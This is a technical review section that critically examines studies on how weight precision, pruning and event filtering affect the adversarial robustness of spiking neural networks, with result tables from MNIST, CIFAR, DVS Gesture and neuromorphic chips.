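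An evaluation should increase the number of attack steps until accuracy stops falling, which for SNNs may take 1,000 steps or more. It should then increase the perturbation limit ε until accuracy collapses. At ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn every image the same grey, so no network can do better than chance. If the accuracy of a 4-bit network levels off well above chance as ε approaches 0.5, the attack is failing. Accuracy that rises at a larger ε points to the same problem, as did the rise in the number of surviving boxes for EMS-YOLO.

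Gradient-free attacks, such as the Square Attack, provide a further check. If one of them defeats images that PGD could not, the gradients were misleading. If it defeats no further images, that is weaker evidence that the gradients were reliable when the SNN outputs only spike counts, because these are very coarse scores. In a laboratory test, the attack could avoid this problem by using the final membrane potentials of the output neurons. If the input coding is random, every attack should average over several encodings. An image should count as robust only if all of these attacks fail on it.

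The computing time is manageable for small networks. Wang, Zhao and colleagues took 15.4 seconds to run 100 steps of their attack on 256 CIFAR-10 images with one A100 graphics processor, compared with 11.3 seconds for the standard surrogate. At that speed, 1,000 steps on all 10,000 test images would take about 1.7 hours for each bit width, plus the time to tune the surrogate.

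## Weight precision in spiking networks: tests on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and a neuromorphic chip

In *Security-Aware Approximate Spiking Neural Networks* (Ahmad, Siddique and Hoque, 2023), 8-bit weights did about as well as 32-bit ones across all the settings tested. The paper nevertheless makes the boldest claim that low-precision weights protect an SNN. It reports that "precision scaling" (storing the weights in a different number format) cut the accuracy lost to a PGD attack from 72 to 17 percentage points. The detailed results do not support this, because those two figures come from networks with different amounts of pruning.

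In *Securing Deep Spiking Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks through Inherent Structural Parameters*, El-Allami, Marchisio and colleagues (2020) name MNIST and Fashion-MNIST as typical test sets for SNNs. Ahmad and colleagues ran their precision tests only on MNIST.

### Deleting small weights

Their network has three convolutional, two pooling and two fully connected layers of LIF neurons, and it classifies 97 per cent of clean test digits correctly. They train it at full precision and use it to create adversarial images. Then, without retraining, they round its weights, delete every connection whose weight is below a cut-off, and test the result on those images. The rule as written would delete all negative weights, so they presumably compare absolute values.

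They call the cut-off the approximation level, and give a formula for it:

level = (c·N/T) · min(1, V/θ) · w̄

Here c is the number of connections, N the number of spikes in T time steps, V the membrane potential, θ the firing threshold and w̄ the mean rounded weight. (The printed formula has a sum in place of w̄, but the text calls it a mean.) A neuron with 100 connections, 8 spikes in 32 steps, a potential at the threshold and a mean weight of 0.001 gets a level of 0.025. If it spikes twice as often, the level doubles. The rule therefore prunes neurons more heavily the more often they spike, which is odd, since one would expect the most active neurons to matter most. But in most of the experiments, Ahmad and colleagues fixed the level.

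The table shows the effect of deletion at a threshold of 0.25 and 32 time steps. Both attacks had ε = 0.9.

| Level | Clean | PGD | Retained | BIM | Retained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (nothing deleted) | 96% | 89% | 0.93 | 82% | 0.85 |
| 0.01 | 93% | 77% | 0.83 | 71% | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 51% | 25% | 0.49 | not given | |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 1.00 | not given | |

At level 0.01, deletion lowers clean accuracy by only three points, but retained robustness falls by about a tenth. At level 0.1, the attack succeeds on about half of the digits that the network still classifies correctly when unattacked. At level 1, retained robustness is perfect, but the network's accuracy is no better than chance. The pattern is milder in a smaller SNN in the same paper, where retained robustness at ε = 0.5 falls from 0.98 with no deletion to 0.77 at level 0.1.

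Deleting small weights without retraining made these networks more vulnerable to adversarial images than their loss of clean accuracy explains. The pruned networks did worse than the original even though the adversarial images were generated from the original, which should have put it at a disadvantage.

Rounding to 8 bits disturbs the weights much less. If the largest weight is 1, it changes each weight by at most 0.004, whereas deletion can change a weight by up to 0.01 at level 0.01 and up to 0.1 at level 0.1. Deletion at level 0.1 can therefore change a single weight more than 4-bit rounding can, since the limit there is 0.071, although deletion leaves the large weights unchanged.

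### Where the fall from 72 to 17 points comes from

Ahmad and colleagues compared three number formats: FP32, the ordinary 32-bit floating-point format; FP16, a 16-bit floating-point format with about three significant decimal digits; and INT8, an 8-bit integer with a scale factor. The main comparison uses a threshold of 0.25, 32 time steps and PGD at ε = 1.0. The unpruned network scores 97 per cent on clean images at this setting.

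| Level | Format | Accuracy under PGD | Points lost from 97% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | Not scaled | 25% | 72 |
| 0.01 | FP32 | 88% | 9 |
| 0.01 | FP16 | 80% | 17 |
| 0.01 | INT8 | 80% | 17 |

The abstract compares the top row with the bottom row. Between them the level drops from 0.1 to 0.01, so the bottom row's network keeps many more of its connections. That change alone, with the weights still in FP32, cuts the loss from 72 points to 9. Converting the weights to INT8 then raises the loss to 17, so lower precision made the result worse at the setting the paper uses to promote precision scaling.

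At a threshold of 0.75, with everything else the same, the order reverses: FP32 scores 84 per cent, FP16 89 and INT8 92. This setting alone would suggest that rounding helps.

The results also give reason to doubt that differences of this size are meaningful. In the deletion experiment, the pruned network with level 0.01, a threshold of 0.25 and 32 steps scored 77 per cent under PGD at ε = 0.9. In the precision experiment, the FP32 network with the same settings scored 88 per cent at ε = 1.0, although the larger perturbation limit should have produced the lower score. This unexplained 11-point gap between two runs is larger than the 8-point effects of the number format.

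### Averages over the 63 settings

Ahmad and colleagues tested nine thresholds from 0.25 to 2.25 and seven time-step counts from 32 to 80, all at level 0.01 and ε = 1.0. They print every score but no averages. Averaging the 63 scores in each grid gives these results:

| Attack | FP32 | FP16 | INT8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD | 46.8% | 47.2% | 46.8% |
| BIM | 50.4% | 52.1% | 52.3% |

Under PGD, the FP32 and INT8 scores have the same total. INT8 did better than FP32 in 17 settings, worse in 13 and equally well in 33. Its largest gain was 8 points and its largest loss was 14.

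Of the 63 networks, 25 scored 16 per cent or less in all three formats, so their settings are no use for comparing precision. Most of these 25 have high thresholds, and Ahmad and colleagues point out that too few neurons may then fire for the network to work. Excluding the 25 raises the average to 69.0 per cent for both FP32 and INT8.

The BIM results do favour low precision, with INT8 beating FP32 in 35 settings and losing in only 4, for an average gain of 1.8 points. But FP16 shows nearly all of the same gain, so rounding is unlikely to be the cause. For a weight between 0.5 and 1, FP16 rounding changes the value by at most about 0.0002, roughly a sixteenth of the largest 8-bit error. If rounding mattered, the FP16 results should be close to FP32 and further from INT8, but they are closer to INT8. Under PGD, FP16 differs from INT8 by 0.9 points per setting on average, and from FP32 by 2.1.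 The FP32 results probably differ for another reason, perhaps a fresh run of the attack or new random spike trains at the input.

The grids are also inconsistent with each other. At a threshold of 1.0 and 48 time steps, the pruned FP32 network keeps 97 per cent accuracy under PGD, the best result in the paper. In the clean grid, the unpruned network has 10 per cent accuracy at the same setting. That is chance level, and pruning and attacking such a network cannot raise its accuracy to 97 per cent. In six settings, the attacked FP32 network scores more than 10 points higher than the clean one. Either the clean grid contains errors or the two grids come from different networks.

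The PGD and BIM results also differ far more than they should, since BIM is PGD without the random start. With a threshold of 1.0 and 56 steps, the FP32 network scores 9 per cent under PGD and 89 per cent under BIM. With a threshold of 1.25 and 48 steps, it scores 86 per cent under PGD and 16 per cent under BIM. We suspect that the PGD grid came from separately trained networks. If so, comparing formats within one grid would still be valid, but comparing the PGD grid with the clean grid would not.

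Ahmad and colleagues' proposal is more modest than their abstract suggests, because the algorithm searches for a good combination of threshold, time steps, level and format. These are the combinations it chose.

| Threshold and steps | Chosen for PGD | Chosen for BIM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25, 32 | FP32: 88% | INT8: 80% |
| 0.75, 32 | INT8: 92% | FP16: 91% |
| 1.0, 48 | FP32: 97% | INT8: 96% |

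In every row the preferred format depends on the attack, so a designer who doesn't know which attack to expect could not use these results to choose a precision. The search also scores each combination on the same test images used for the final result, so the winners will look somewhat better than they are.

The level again has more influence than the format. With a threshold of 0.75, 32 steps and a level of 0.01, the three formats score between 67 and 69 per cent under BIM. Increasing the level to 0.013 with FP16 weights raises the score to 91 per cent. It is strange that deleting a few more connections helps so much, and a result this sensitive to the level needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

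### A perturbation limit of 1.0

If pixels run from 0 to 1, an attacker with ε = 1.0 can turn any image into any other, and no network should do better than chance. Accuracy of 88 per cent at this ε would mean that the attack had failed.

The paper's figures suggest that the scale may be different. Accuracy falls to 10 per cent at ε = 1.5, but if pixels ranged from 0 to 1, raising ε above 1.0 would allow no further change to the image. Researchers often normalise MNIST by subtracting the mean brightness and dividing by the standard deviation, which is about 0.31. On that scale, ε = 1.0 allows a change of about 79 brightness levels, which is still large for a network trained without attacked images. For comparison, Ye and colleagues' ordinary MNIST network scored zero under attack.

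El-Allami and colleagues trained a spiking version of LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on MNIST with many combinations of threshold and time steps, and gave the attacker full knowledge of each network. Under PGD at ε = 1, the accuracy of a network with a threshold of 0.25 and 56 steps fell from 95 to 8 per cent. Ahmad and colleagues' pruned FP32 network kept 63 per cent at the same setting. The networks are similar but not identical, so the comparison is loose, but PGD can evidently break an SNN of this kind at ε = 1.

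Another of El-Allami and colleagues' networks, with a threshold of 0.75 and 72 steps, lost only 6 points from 97 per cent under the same attack. They regard such settings as "sweet spots" for secure SNNs, and report up to 85 per cent higher robustness than a conventional network. The difference may instead arise because the surrogate gradient suits some thresholds much better than others, as it did for the leak factors in the previous section. Their results do show that clean accuracy alone is a poor guide to which settings will withstand attack. Even on clean images, some settings give less than 16 per cent accuracy while neighbouring settings exceed 89 per cent, so a result from a single setting is weak evidence.

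Ahmad and colleagues describe an attacker who knows the architecture but not the threshold, the number of time steps, the precision or the level. The printed algorithm contradicts this, because it creates the adversarial images on a network with the same threshold and number of time steps as the target. Either way, the attacks are transferred from another network, so they can fail simply because the target responds differently from that network.

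Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, tested conventional networks that decode brain signals from EEG recordings. They attacked each compressed version directly, using recordings from nine people and three random seeds. Under PGD at ε = 0.005, the EEGNet model's accuracy stayed between 22 and 24 per cent, whether its weights were full precision, half pruned, rounded to 8 bits after training or rounded to 8 bits during it. They conclude that resistance to direct attacks is distinct from resistance to transferred ones. The similar accuracy at 8 bits and full precision agrees with the averages for the spiking digit networks.

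### Filtering events instead of rounding weights

In Ahmad and colleagues' other main result, accuracy on DVS Gesture recovered to within 2 points of clean accuracy after two attacks had cut it from 92 per cent to 12 and 10 per cent. The Sparse Attack uses the network's loss to choose which events to change, and the Frame Attack adds events at the border of the recording.

The defence is called approximate quantization-aware filtering, but it quantises time stamps, not weights. The filter rounds the time of each event to a multiple of a fixed step, then checks the surrounding pixels. The algorithm as printed deletes an event if nothing near it has happened recently or if that part of the image has been too active.

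| Time step | Level | Sparse Attack | Frame Attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.015 | 0.1 | 90.0% | 91.1% |
| 0.01 | 0.15 | 88.4% | 89.9% |
| 0 | 0.001 | 84.3% | 88.2% |

A step of 0 presumably means no rounding, and the filter still recovers most of the lost accuracy at that setting. The rows also differ in how many connections were deleted, so the remaining 3 to 6 points cannot be attributed to rounding the times. Because the filter cleans the input before the network receives it, it would work much the same with 32-bit weights, and its results are not evidence about weight precision.

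The attacks were also easy for a filter to catch. In *Adversarial Attacks on Spiking Convolutional Neural Networks for Event-based Vision*, Büchel, Lenz and colleagues (2021) implemented the Sparse Attack themselves and found that it changed a median of 227,343 events per gesture recording. Their own attack, SpikeFool, needed about 200 and succeeded more often. It tends to insert small patches of events in a few important places. Because events in a patch have close neighbours, many would probably pass a filter that looks for isolated events. An attacker who knew about the filter could also design the attack to evade it.

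### Attacks on an 8-bit chip

Büchel and colleagues also ran adversarial inputs on Speck2b, a neuromorphic chip with 8-bit weights. They say they were the first to demonstrate such inputs directly on neuromorphic hardware.

SpikeFool repeatedly uses DeepFool to estimate the smallest successful perturbation, picks a few events that would have the same effect, and rounds the result to whole events. When the input is already close to being misclassified, the estimated change becomes tiny and may not add or remove a single output spike. Büchel and colleagues therefore set a minimum step, which raised the attack's success rate to above 99 per cent, from 12.9 per cent on 100 samples from N-MNIST, an event-camera version of MNIST. A compressed SNN could look robust only because the same minimum step was unsuitable for it.

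Rounding the weights to 8 bits hardly affected clean accuracy, which went from 85.05 to 85.2 per cent on N-MNIST and stayed at 84.2 per cent for the gesture network. For the hardware test, 777 gesture samples were attacked in simulation and then replayed on the chip. The attack fooled the simulated network on 93.28 per cent of them and the chip on 88.05 per cent, or about 41 fewer samples. A typical successful attack raised the number of spikes by 9.3 per cent.

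The 5-point difference may have several causes, so it does not show that 8-bit weights protect the network. The simulation worked in discrete time steps, while the chip processes each event as it arrives. Converting the attacked recordings back into lists of events loses detail, and the chip drops some events when too many arrive together. Büchel and colleagues also left out the few events that the attack had deleted. They name weight precision as another possible cause, but they did not simulate an 8-bit network, so its contribution is unknown.

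Results with their adversarial patches suggest that dropped events matter more. A patch is a fixed cluster of events, placed at random within the area of the gesture, that is meant to make the network classify any gesture as a chosen target. The average success rate over the 11 target gestures was 77.0 per cent in simulation and 67.7 per cent on the chip. More than half of that fall came from one target, "arm roll", whose success rate dropped from 63.6 to 5.0 per cent because the chip could not process all the events. Without arm roll, the averages were 78.3 and 74.0 per cent. For four targets, the patch worked better on the chip than in simulation.

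The chip test does show that an attacker who has only a simulation of the network can prepare inputs that fool the 8-bit hardware most of the time. The 8-bit weights and all the other differences between the chip and the simulation, combined, were not enough to stop this.

### Below 8 bits

Ahmad and colleagues tested no precision lower than INT8, so their results cannot show what happens below 8 bits. No published experiment appears to have attacked the same SNN at several widths between 2 and 7 bits, with new adversarial images for each width and a full-precision version for comparison. Two studies come closest to this.

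Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Weight Quantization Method for Spiking Neural Networks and Analysis of Adversarial Robustness*, used FGSM to attack SNNs on CIFAR-10 before and after quantisation. They tested direct coding, rate coding and two codes that use spike timing, each with firing thresholds from 0.4 to 1.0. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a VGG-9 with direct coding lost to their medium and strong attacks, apparently at ε = 8/255 and 16/255.

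| Threshold | Medium: before | After | Strong: before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 21.6 | 7.5 | 46.6 | 23.2 |
| 0.6 | 19.3 | 11.3 | 41.2 | 26.7 |
| 0.8 | 19.1 | 13.4 | 38.9 | 42.9 |
| 1.0 | 17.1 | 13.4 | 30.1 | 44.3 |

Quantisation reduced the loss under the medium attack at every threshold. Under the strong attack, it halved the loss at a threshold of 0.4 but increased it by almost half at 1.0. A higher threshold went with a smaller loss before quantisation and a larger loss afterwards. This fits the single-neuron calculation, where the same rounding also helped at one threshold and hurt at another. However, there was only one network per setting, so chance could explain some of the pattern.

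Averaged over the four codes and three attack strengths, the gap in accuracy loss between the best and worst thresholds grew by 73.23 per cent after quantisation. For direct coding under the strong attack, it grew from 16.5 to 21.1 points. The 73.23 per cent figure, which appears in the abstract, therefore describes how strongly the loss depends on the threshold, not a 73 per cent loss of robustness. The loss itself did not grow on average. Under the strong attack, it fell from 22.7 to 20.1 points over the 15 combinations with results both before and after quantisation.

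That fall is not evidence of better robustness either, because a network that has already lost accuracy to rounding has fewer points left to lose. The tables list points lost but not the clean accuracies needed to calculate retained robustness. The attack also uses a single step, and single-step attacks are unreliable on SNNs (see previous sections).

Li, Li and colleagues then ran a network on the PKU-NC64C neuromorphic chip and compared it with the software version. Attacks of three strengths reduced accuracy by 7.0, 10.0 and 24.5 points on the chip, and by 5.4, 12.0 and 23.3 points in software, so moving to hardware made little difference once the weights had been quantised. The tables do not give the number of bits. The paper cites a chip with 64 million one-bit synapses from an overlapping group of researchers, so the weights may have been very coarse, but this is weak evidence. According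 to the abstract, raising the firing threshold influences robustness more than lowering the number of bits, which in turn has more influence than using a sparser code.

The other study certainly used fewer than 8 bits. Kaczmarek (2026), in *Benchmarking the Energy Cost of Assurance in Neuromorphic Edge Robotics*, ran an SNN with 4-bit weights on BrainChip's Akida AKD1000, a commercial neuromorphic processor. The network monitors simulated sensor data from a lunar rover, and an attack succeeds if the network reports a fault as normal operation. PGD at ε = 0.1, measured on the normalised input current, succeeded 82.1 per cent of the time against the undefended network, so 4-bit weights do not make an SNN safe. The experiment cannot show whether they make it less safe, because it has no higher-precision version for comparison. The chip could not run one, as it typically supports weights of 1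 to 4 bits.

Kaczmarek's subject is a set of three defences, and the 4-bit weights stay the same throughout.

| Configuration | Clean F1 score | PGD success | Timing-shift success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 0.86 | 82.1% | 75.8% |
| Probabilistic input code | 0.85 | 45.9% | 35.0% |
| Also adaptive thresholds | 0.86 | 32.1% | 30.2% |
| Also restricted learning | 0.87 | 18.7% | 25.1% |

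The F1 score combines the share of faults the network detects with the share of its alarms that are correct. The input code represents each stretch of input as probabilities over possible spike patterns. Adaptive thresholds rise after each spike and then decay, which suppresses bursts. This network keeps learning while in use, so the last defence slows learning in connections whose weights have been changing erratically.

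Confirming these gains would require stronger attacks. PGD used only 10 steps with ordinary surrogate gradients, and each defence changes the function those gradients approximate. The timing shifts were random, so they test tolerance to noise. The perturbation limits also look inconsistent with the step size. Ten steps of 0.01 can move an input by at most 0.1 from its starting point, yet raising ε from 0.1 to 0.15 increased the attack's success against the undefended network from 82.1 to 93.5 per cent. That can only happen if the attack started from a random point, but the listed settings do not mention a random start.

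Experiments that vary the bit width below 8 measure properties other than adversarial robustness. *Quantization of Spiking Neural Networks Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compares SNNs at 2, 4, 6 and 8 bits by their accuracy and by how far quantisation shifts the distribution of their neurons' firing rates. At 2 bits, on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, uniform rounding over a wide range gave 51.6 per cent accuracy. LQ-Net, which learns the permitted values, gave 74.4 per cent over the same range. Two 2-bit networks can therefore differ in accuracy by about 23 points before any attack.

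The firing rates recover more slowly than accuracy. At 6 bits, uniform rounding scored 73.7 per cent over a wide range and 74.9 per cent over a narrow one, but firing rates shifted by 0.014 and 0.008 respectively. A network can therefore pass an accuracy test while its neurons fire at noticeably different rates from the original's, which may change how it responds to an attack. Sun and colleagues counted flipped spikes in 2-bit networks, but only on ordinary images. Counting them on attacked images in the same networks would be a small addition.

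## Sparse spiking networks trained against attacks

Researchers have tested the adversarial robustness of pruned SNNs more carefully than that of SNNs with low-precision weights, though nearly all of the evidence on pruning comes from one study. Schmolli and colleagues pruned SNNs to as much as 99 per cent sparsity, attacked them with an ensemble of surrogate gradients, and compared them with an unpruned SNN trained the same way. They trained all the networks on attacked images, so the study measures how much of the robustness gained from that training remains after pruning.

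### From a robust ANN to a sparse SNN

The method does most of its training on a conventional artificial neural network (ANN) before converting it to an SNN. It extends a method that Özdenizci and Legenstein designed for dense networks. After experiments like those of Sharmin and colleagues, most researchers assumed that SNNs trained directly with spikes were more robust than converted ones. Özdenizci and Legenstein challenged this assumption by converting an ANN that was already robust.

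Schmolli and colleagues first train a dense ANN for 100 epochs with TRADES, using ten-step PGD at ε = 2/255. They then prune it by one of three rules. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights in each layer. Uniform robust pruning uses HYDRA's learned scores and applies the same sparsity to every layer. Non-uniform robust pruning uses HARP, which also learns each layer's sparsity. Finally, they train the remaining weights adversarially for another 30 epochs.

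The SNN keeps the ANN's weights and pruning mask but replaces its ReLU neurons with integrate-and-fire neurons without leak. It uses direct coding and eight time steps. The ANN's batch-normalisation layers subtract the mean from their inputs, divide by the standard deviation, and then apply a learned scale and shift. The SNN keeps the scale and shift but re-estimates the mean and variance across both time steps and images, because spikes have different statistics from ReLU activations.

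Schmolli and colleagues set the firing thresholds from observed inputs. They run training images through the network for 100 time steps and set the first layer's threshold at the 99.7th percentile of its summed inputs. They repeat this layer by layer, then multiply every threshold by 0.3 so that more spikes get through. For example, if the percentile is 2.0, a neuron that receives 0.25 at every step would first spike at step 8. With the threshold reduced to 0.6, it spikes at steps 3 and 6.

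Finally, 80 epochs of adversarial fine-tuning adjust the weights, the thresholds and the batch-normalisation parameters. The quantity to minimise is the average of

L(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ within ε of x of KL(f(x′) ‖ f(x))

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the class probabilities for the attacked image differ from those for the clean one, and β = 2 sets the weight of this term in the loss. A single gradient step from a random starting point produces the attacked image x′, again with ε = 2/255. The mask multiplies every weight update, so deleted connections stay at zero.

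### Training a sparse SNN directly

Schmolli and colleagues also trained sparse SNNs adversarially from scratch, with either random connections or the pruned ANN's connections. The table compares them with the converted network. All three are VGG-16 networks with 90 per cent sparsity on CIFAR-10, and every attack uses ε = 8/255.

| Training | Clean | PGD ensemble | Auto-PGD ensemble | Square, 5,000 queries |
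| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct, random connections | 87.4% | 11.9% | 8.8% | 32.2% |
| Direct, ANN's connections | 88.2% | 9.7% | 7.1% | 33.9% |
| Converted from the ANN | 89.5% | 26.1% | 21.1% | 36.3% |

Reusing the ANN's connections without its weights did not help, because HYDRA had selected those connections to suit the ANN's weights, and the directly trained network started from different weights.

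Direct training did worse partly because attack steps take a lot of computation on an SNN. The direct networks therefore trained against a one-step attack, while the ANN trained against a ten-step attack. Even so, 350 epochs of direct training took 40.6 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 24.5 hours for the whole conversion method. Schmolli and colleagues tried to add the regularisation that other robust SNNs use, but training became unstable at this sparsity.

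The CIFAR-10 ANN was also trained on extra images with machine-generated labels, which the paper mentions only for the ANN. Part of the 14-point gap under PGD may therefore come from more data and stronger training attacks, which conversion makes practical, rather than from conversion itself.

Under the Square Attack, the converted network leads by only 2 to 4 points. All three networks keep more accuracy under this attack than under PGD, so it probably misses many weaknesses in the direct networks that gradient-based attacks can find.

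### How much robustness pruning costs

The next table gives CIFAR-10 results for the converted VGG-16 under ten-step PGD with the surrogate ensemble. Retained robustness is calculated from the reported accuracies.

| Pruning | Sparsity | Clean | PGD, 2/255 | Retained | PGD, 8/255 | Retained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 92.0% | 74.9% | 0.81 | 27.9% | 0.30 |
| Magnitude | 70% | 92.0% | 75.3% | 0.82 | 30.0% | 0.33 |
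| | 90% | 88.7% | 68.0% | 0.77 | 26.1% | 0.29 |
| | 95% | 78.7% | 52.6% | 0.67 | 23.0% | 0.29 |
| | 99% | 44.9% | 17.9% | 0.40 | 9.2% | 0.20 |
| Uniform robust | 70% | 90.9% | 72.8% | 0.80 | 28.2% | 0.31 |
| | 90% | 89.5% | 69.9% | 0.78 | 26.1% | 0.29 |
| | 95% | 86.9% | 64.3% | 0.74 | 23.7% | 0.27 |
| | 99% | 69.1% | 38.5% | 0.56 | 15.3% | 0.22 |
| Non-uniform robust | 90% | 89.6% | 71.1% | 0.79 | 23.7% | 0.26 |
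| | 95% | 88.1% | 68.1% | 0.77 | 23.9% | 0.27 |
| | 99% | 85.2% | 61.0% | 0.72 | 22.9% | 0.27 |

Magnitude pruning and uniform robust pruning hardly lower robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 for sparsity of up to 70 per cent. Magnitude pruning at 70 per cent sparsity raises it by two points, but the tables give no spread over repeated training runs, so this may not be a real gain. Non-uniform robust pruning lowers robust accuracy to 25.1 per cent at only 50 per cent sparsity.

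At 99 per cent sparsity, robust accuracy falls proportionally more than clean accuracy under all three pruning rules. With magnitude pruning, the network keeps 49 per cent of the dense SNN's clean accuracy but only 33 per cent of its robust accuracy at 8/255. The shares are 75 and 55 per cent with uniform robust pruning, and 93 and 82 per cent with non-uniform.

The loss of robustness appears at lower sparsity when the perturbation limit is smaller. With magnitude pruning at 95 per cent sparsity, retained robustness has dropped from 0.81 to 0.67 at 2/255 but has hardly changed at 8/255, so a test at the larger limit alone would have missed most of the damage. The networks were trained at 2/255, and at 8/255 even the dense one fails on about 70 per cent of the images it would otherwise classify correctly. The rest are presumably the easiest images, which a pruned network also gets right.

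Choosing which connections to keep for robustness helps little at moderate sparsity. At 90 per cent sparsity, magnitude pruning and uniform robust pruning give the same robust accuracy against attacks of size 8/255, and the non-uniform rule does slightly worse. The learned rules mainly help above 90 per cent, where magnitude pruning destroys clean accuracy.

The strength of the ANN's adversarial training affected robust accuracy more than pruning to 90 per cent sparsity did. When Schmolli and colleagues trained the ANN at ε = 8/255 with a heavier robustness penalty, the 90 per cent sparse SNN's robust accuracy rose from 26.1 to 40.0 per cent, although its clean accuracy fell to 83.2 per cent. Pruning the original dense network to 90 per cent sparsity had lowered robust accuracy by only 1.8 points.

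### Sparse networks lose more in conversion

The appendix tables also give results for the ANNs before conversion. On CIFAR-10, conversion lowers the dense network's clean accuracy by 1.1 points. At 99 per cent sparsity, the loss is 7.0 points with non-uniform pruning (from 92.2 to 85.2 per cent), 15.7 with uniform pruning and 27.2 with magnitude pruning.

Robustness follows the same pattern. Uniform pruning to 99 per cent sparsity lowers retained robustness at 2/255 from 0.88 to 0.81 in the ANN and from 0.81 to 0.56 in the SNN. The attacks on the two kinds of network differ, so the levels are not comparable, but the SNN's drop is much steeper. Results for pruned ANNs may therefore understate the loss in SNNs at extreme sparsity.

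A likely cause is that neurons receiving binary signals need many connections. In the second layer of a VGG-16, each neuron has 576 inputs, and uniform pruning to 99 per cent sparsity leaves about six. Those inputs are real numbers in an ANN, but in the SNN, if each input neuron spikes on one time step in eight, the neuron receives only about six spikes for the whole image. Longer fine-tuning might recover some of the loss, but it could not restore the pruned inputs.

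On CIFAR-100, Schmolli and colleagues used a wide residual network. Robust accuracy here is for the PGD ensemble at ε = 4/255.

| Pruning | Sparsity | ANN clean | SNN clean | SNN robust | SNN retained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 67.5% | 69.6% | 23.3% | 0.33 |
| Magnitude | 90% | 65.3% | 56.6% | 17.6% | 0.31 |
| Uniform robust | 90% | 66.8% | 63.8% | 20.7% | 0.32 |
| Non-uniform robust | 90% | 66.3% | 66.1% | 21.1% | 0.32 |
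| Non-uniform robust | 95% | 66.8% | 62.9% | 18.0% | 0.29 |
| Non-uniform robust | 99% | 60.7% | 44.3% | 11.5% | 0.26 |

At 90 per cent sparsity, robustness falls roughly in line with accuracy. At 99 per cent, even with the non-uniform rule, networks lose more than a third of their clean accuracy and half of their robust accuracy. The mild loss at 99 per cent on CIFAR-10 therefore depends on the task being easy, as it did for pruned ANNs.

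### The same network under different attacks

TinyImageNet, with 200 classes, is the largest test in the study. Schmolli and colleagues applied uniform robust pruning to VGG-11 SNNs and attacked them with ten-step PGD, using either the rate gradient of Bu and colleagues or the surrogate ensemble.

| Sparsity | Clean | Rate gradient, 2/255 | Ensemble, 2/255 | Rate gradient, 4/255 | Ensemble, 4/255 |
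| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 58.0% | 34.7% | 25.8% | 16.4% | 8.9% |
| 50% | 57.3% | 34.7% | 26.1% | 17.2% | 10.1% |
| 70% | 56.9% | 34.0% | 25.9% | 17.3% | 10.1% |
| 90% | 53.7% | 32.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% | 9.2% |
| 95% | 49.4% | 28.2% | 19.6% | 13.3% | 7.2% |

At ε = 4/255, the 90 per cent sparse network has 15.7 per cent accuracy under the rate gradient and 9.2 per cent under the ensemble. A one-step FGSM ensemble lowers accuracy to 14.7 per cent, so one step with each of many surrogates did more damage than ten steps with the rate gradient.

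The choice of attack also affects whether robustness appears to fall only because accuracy does. When pruned to 90 per cent sparsity, the network loses 7.4 per cent of its clean accuracy. At ε = 2/255, it loses 7.8 per cent of its robust accuracy under the rate gradient attack and 10.9 per cent under the ensemble. A researcher using only the weaker rate gradient attack would conclude that sparsity had not affected robustness separately. The difference is small, though, and at 4/255 the 90 per cent sparse network is slightly more accurate than the dense one under the ensemble.

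The ensemble contains 19 ways of approximating the gradient. On the 90 per cent sparse CIFAR-10 network, accuracy under one-step attacks with ε = 8/255 ranged from 50.4 to 88.8 per cent, depending on the approximation. With the surrogate gradient used in training, it was 54.8 per cent. The figure fell to 41.1 per cent when an image counted as robust only if all 19 attacks failed. This is lower than under any single attack because different images were vulnerable to different surrogates.

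Increasing the PGD ensemble from 10 to 40 steps lowered accuracy further, from 27.9 to 25.8 per cent for the dense SNN, from 28.2 to 25.9 for the 70 per cent sparse one, and from 26.1 to 24.3 for the 90 per cent sparse one. Schmolli and colleagues regard these gradual declines as a sign that gradient masking did not distort their results. The differences between sparsities changed little, but accuracy was still falling at 40 steps. The adaptive attack used by Wang, Zhao and colleagues took about 1,000 steps to level off.

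Auto-PGD lowered the 90 per cent sparse network's accuracy to 21.1 per cent, but the paper reports no Auto-PGD result for the dense SNN. If a stronger attack lowered one network's accuracy more than the other's, the estimated effect of pruning on robustness would change.

The query-based tests compare the 90 per cent sparse SNN with its ANN counterpart. Under the Square Attack at ε = 8/255, the ANN leads 61.1 per cent to 52.3 with 500 queries, but the SNN leads 36.3 per cent to 32.7 with 5,000. With non-uniform pruning, the SNN leads 42.2 per cent to 37.0 at 5,000 queries.

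These SNNs take their class scores from the membrane potentials of output neurons that never spike, which avoids the very coarse scores that spike counts give. But the scores still change only when spikes in the previous layer change, so some changes to the input may not affect them, which could slow the attack's search. The Square Attack result is therefore weak evidence that conversion itself adds robustness. It also doesn't show whether sparsity affects robustness, because the test did not include a dense SNN.

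### The energy estimate

Pruning might save energy by removing additions, but it could also waste energy if the remaining neurons had to spike more. Schmolli and colleagues estimated the balance with a formula equivalent to

E = e · average over images of Σᵢ ψᵢ·nᵢ

where e is the energy of one addition, ψᵢ is the number of surviving connections leaving neuron i, and nᵢ is the number of times it spikes. A neuron with 1,000 outgoing connections and 10 spikes causes 10,000 additions. If pruning leaves 100 connections and the neuron spikes 11 times, it causes 1,100.

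| Pruning | Sparsity | Spikes per image | Estimated efficiency gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 276,000 | 1.00× |
| Uniform robust | 50% | 304,000 | 1.50× |
| | 70% | 308,000 | 2.42× |
| | 90% | 317,000 | 6.12× |
| Non-uniform robust | 90% | 302,000 | 2.15× |
| | 95% | 307,000 | 3.10× |
| | 99% | 314,000 | 8.61× |

The number of spikes rose by up to 15 per cent. Deleting positive weights can silence neurons, but here the new batch-normalisation statistics and thresholds would have compensated for the smaller inputs. Fine-tuning could adjust the firing rates further.

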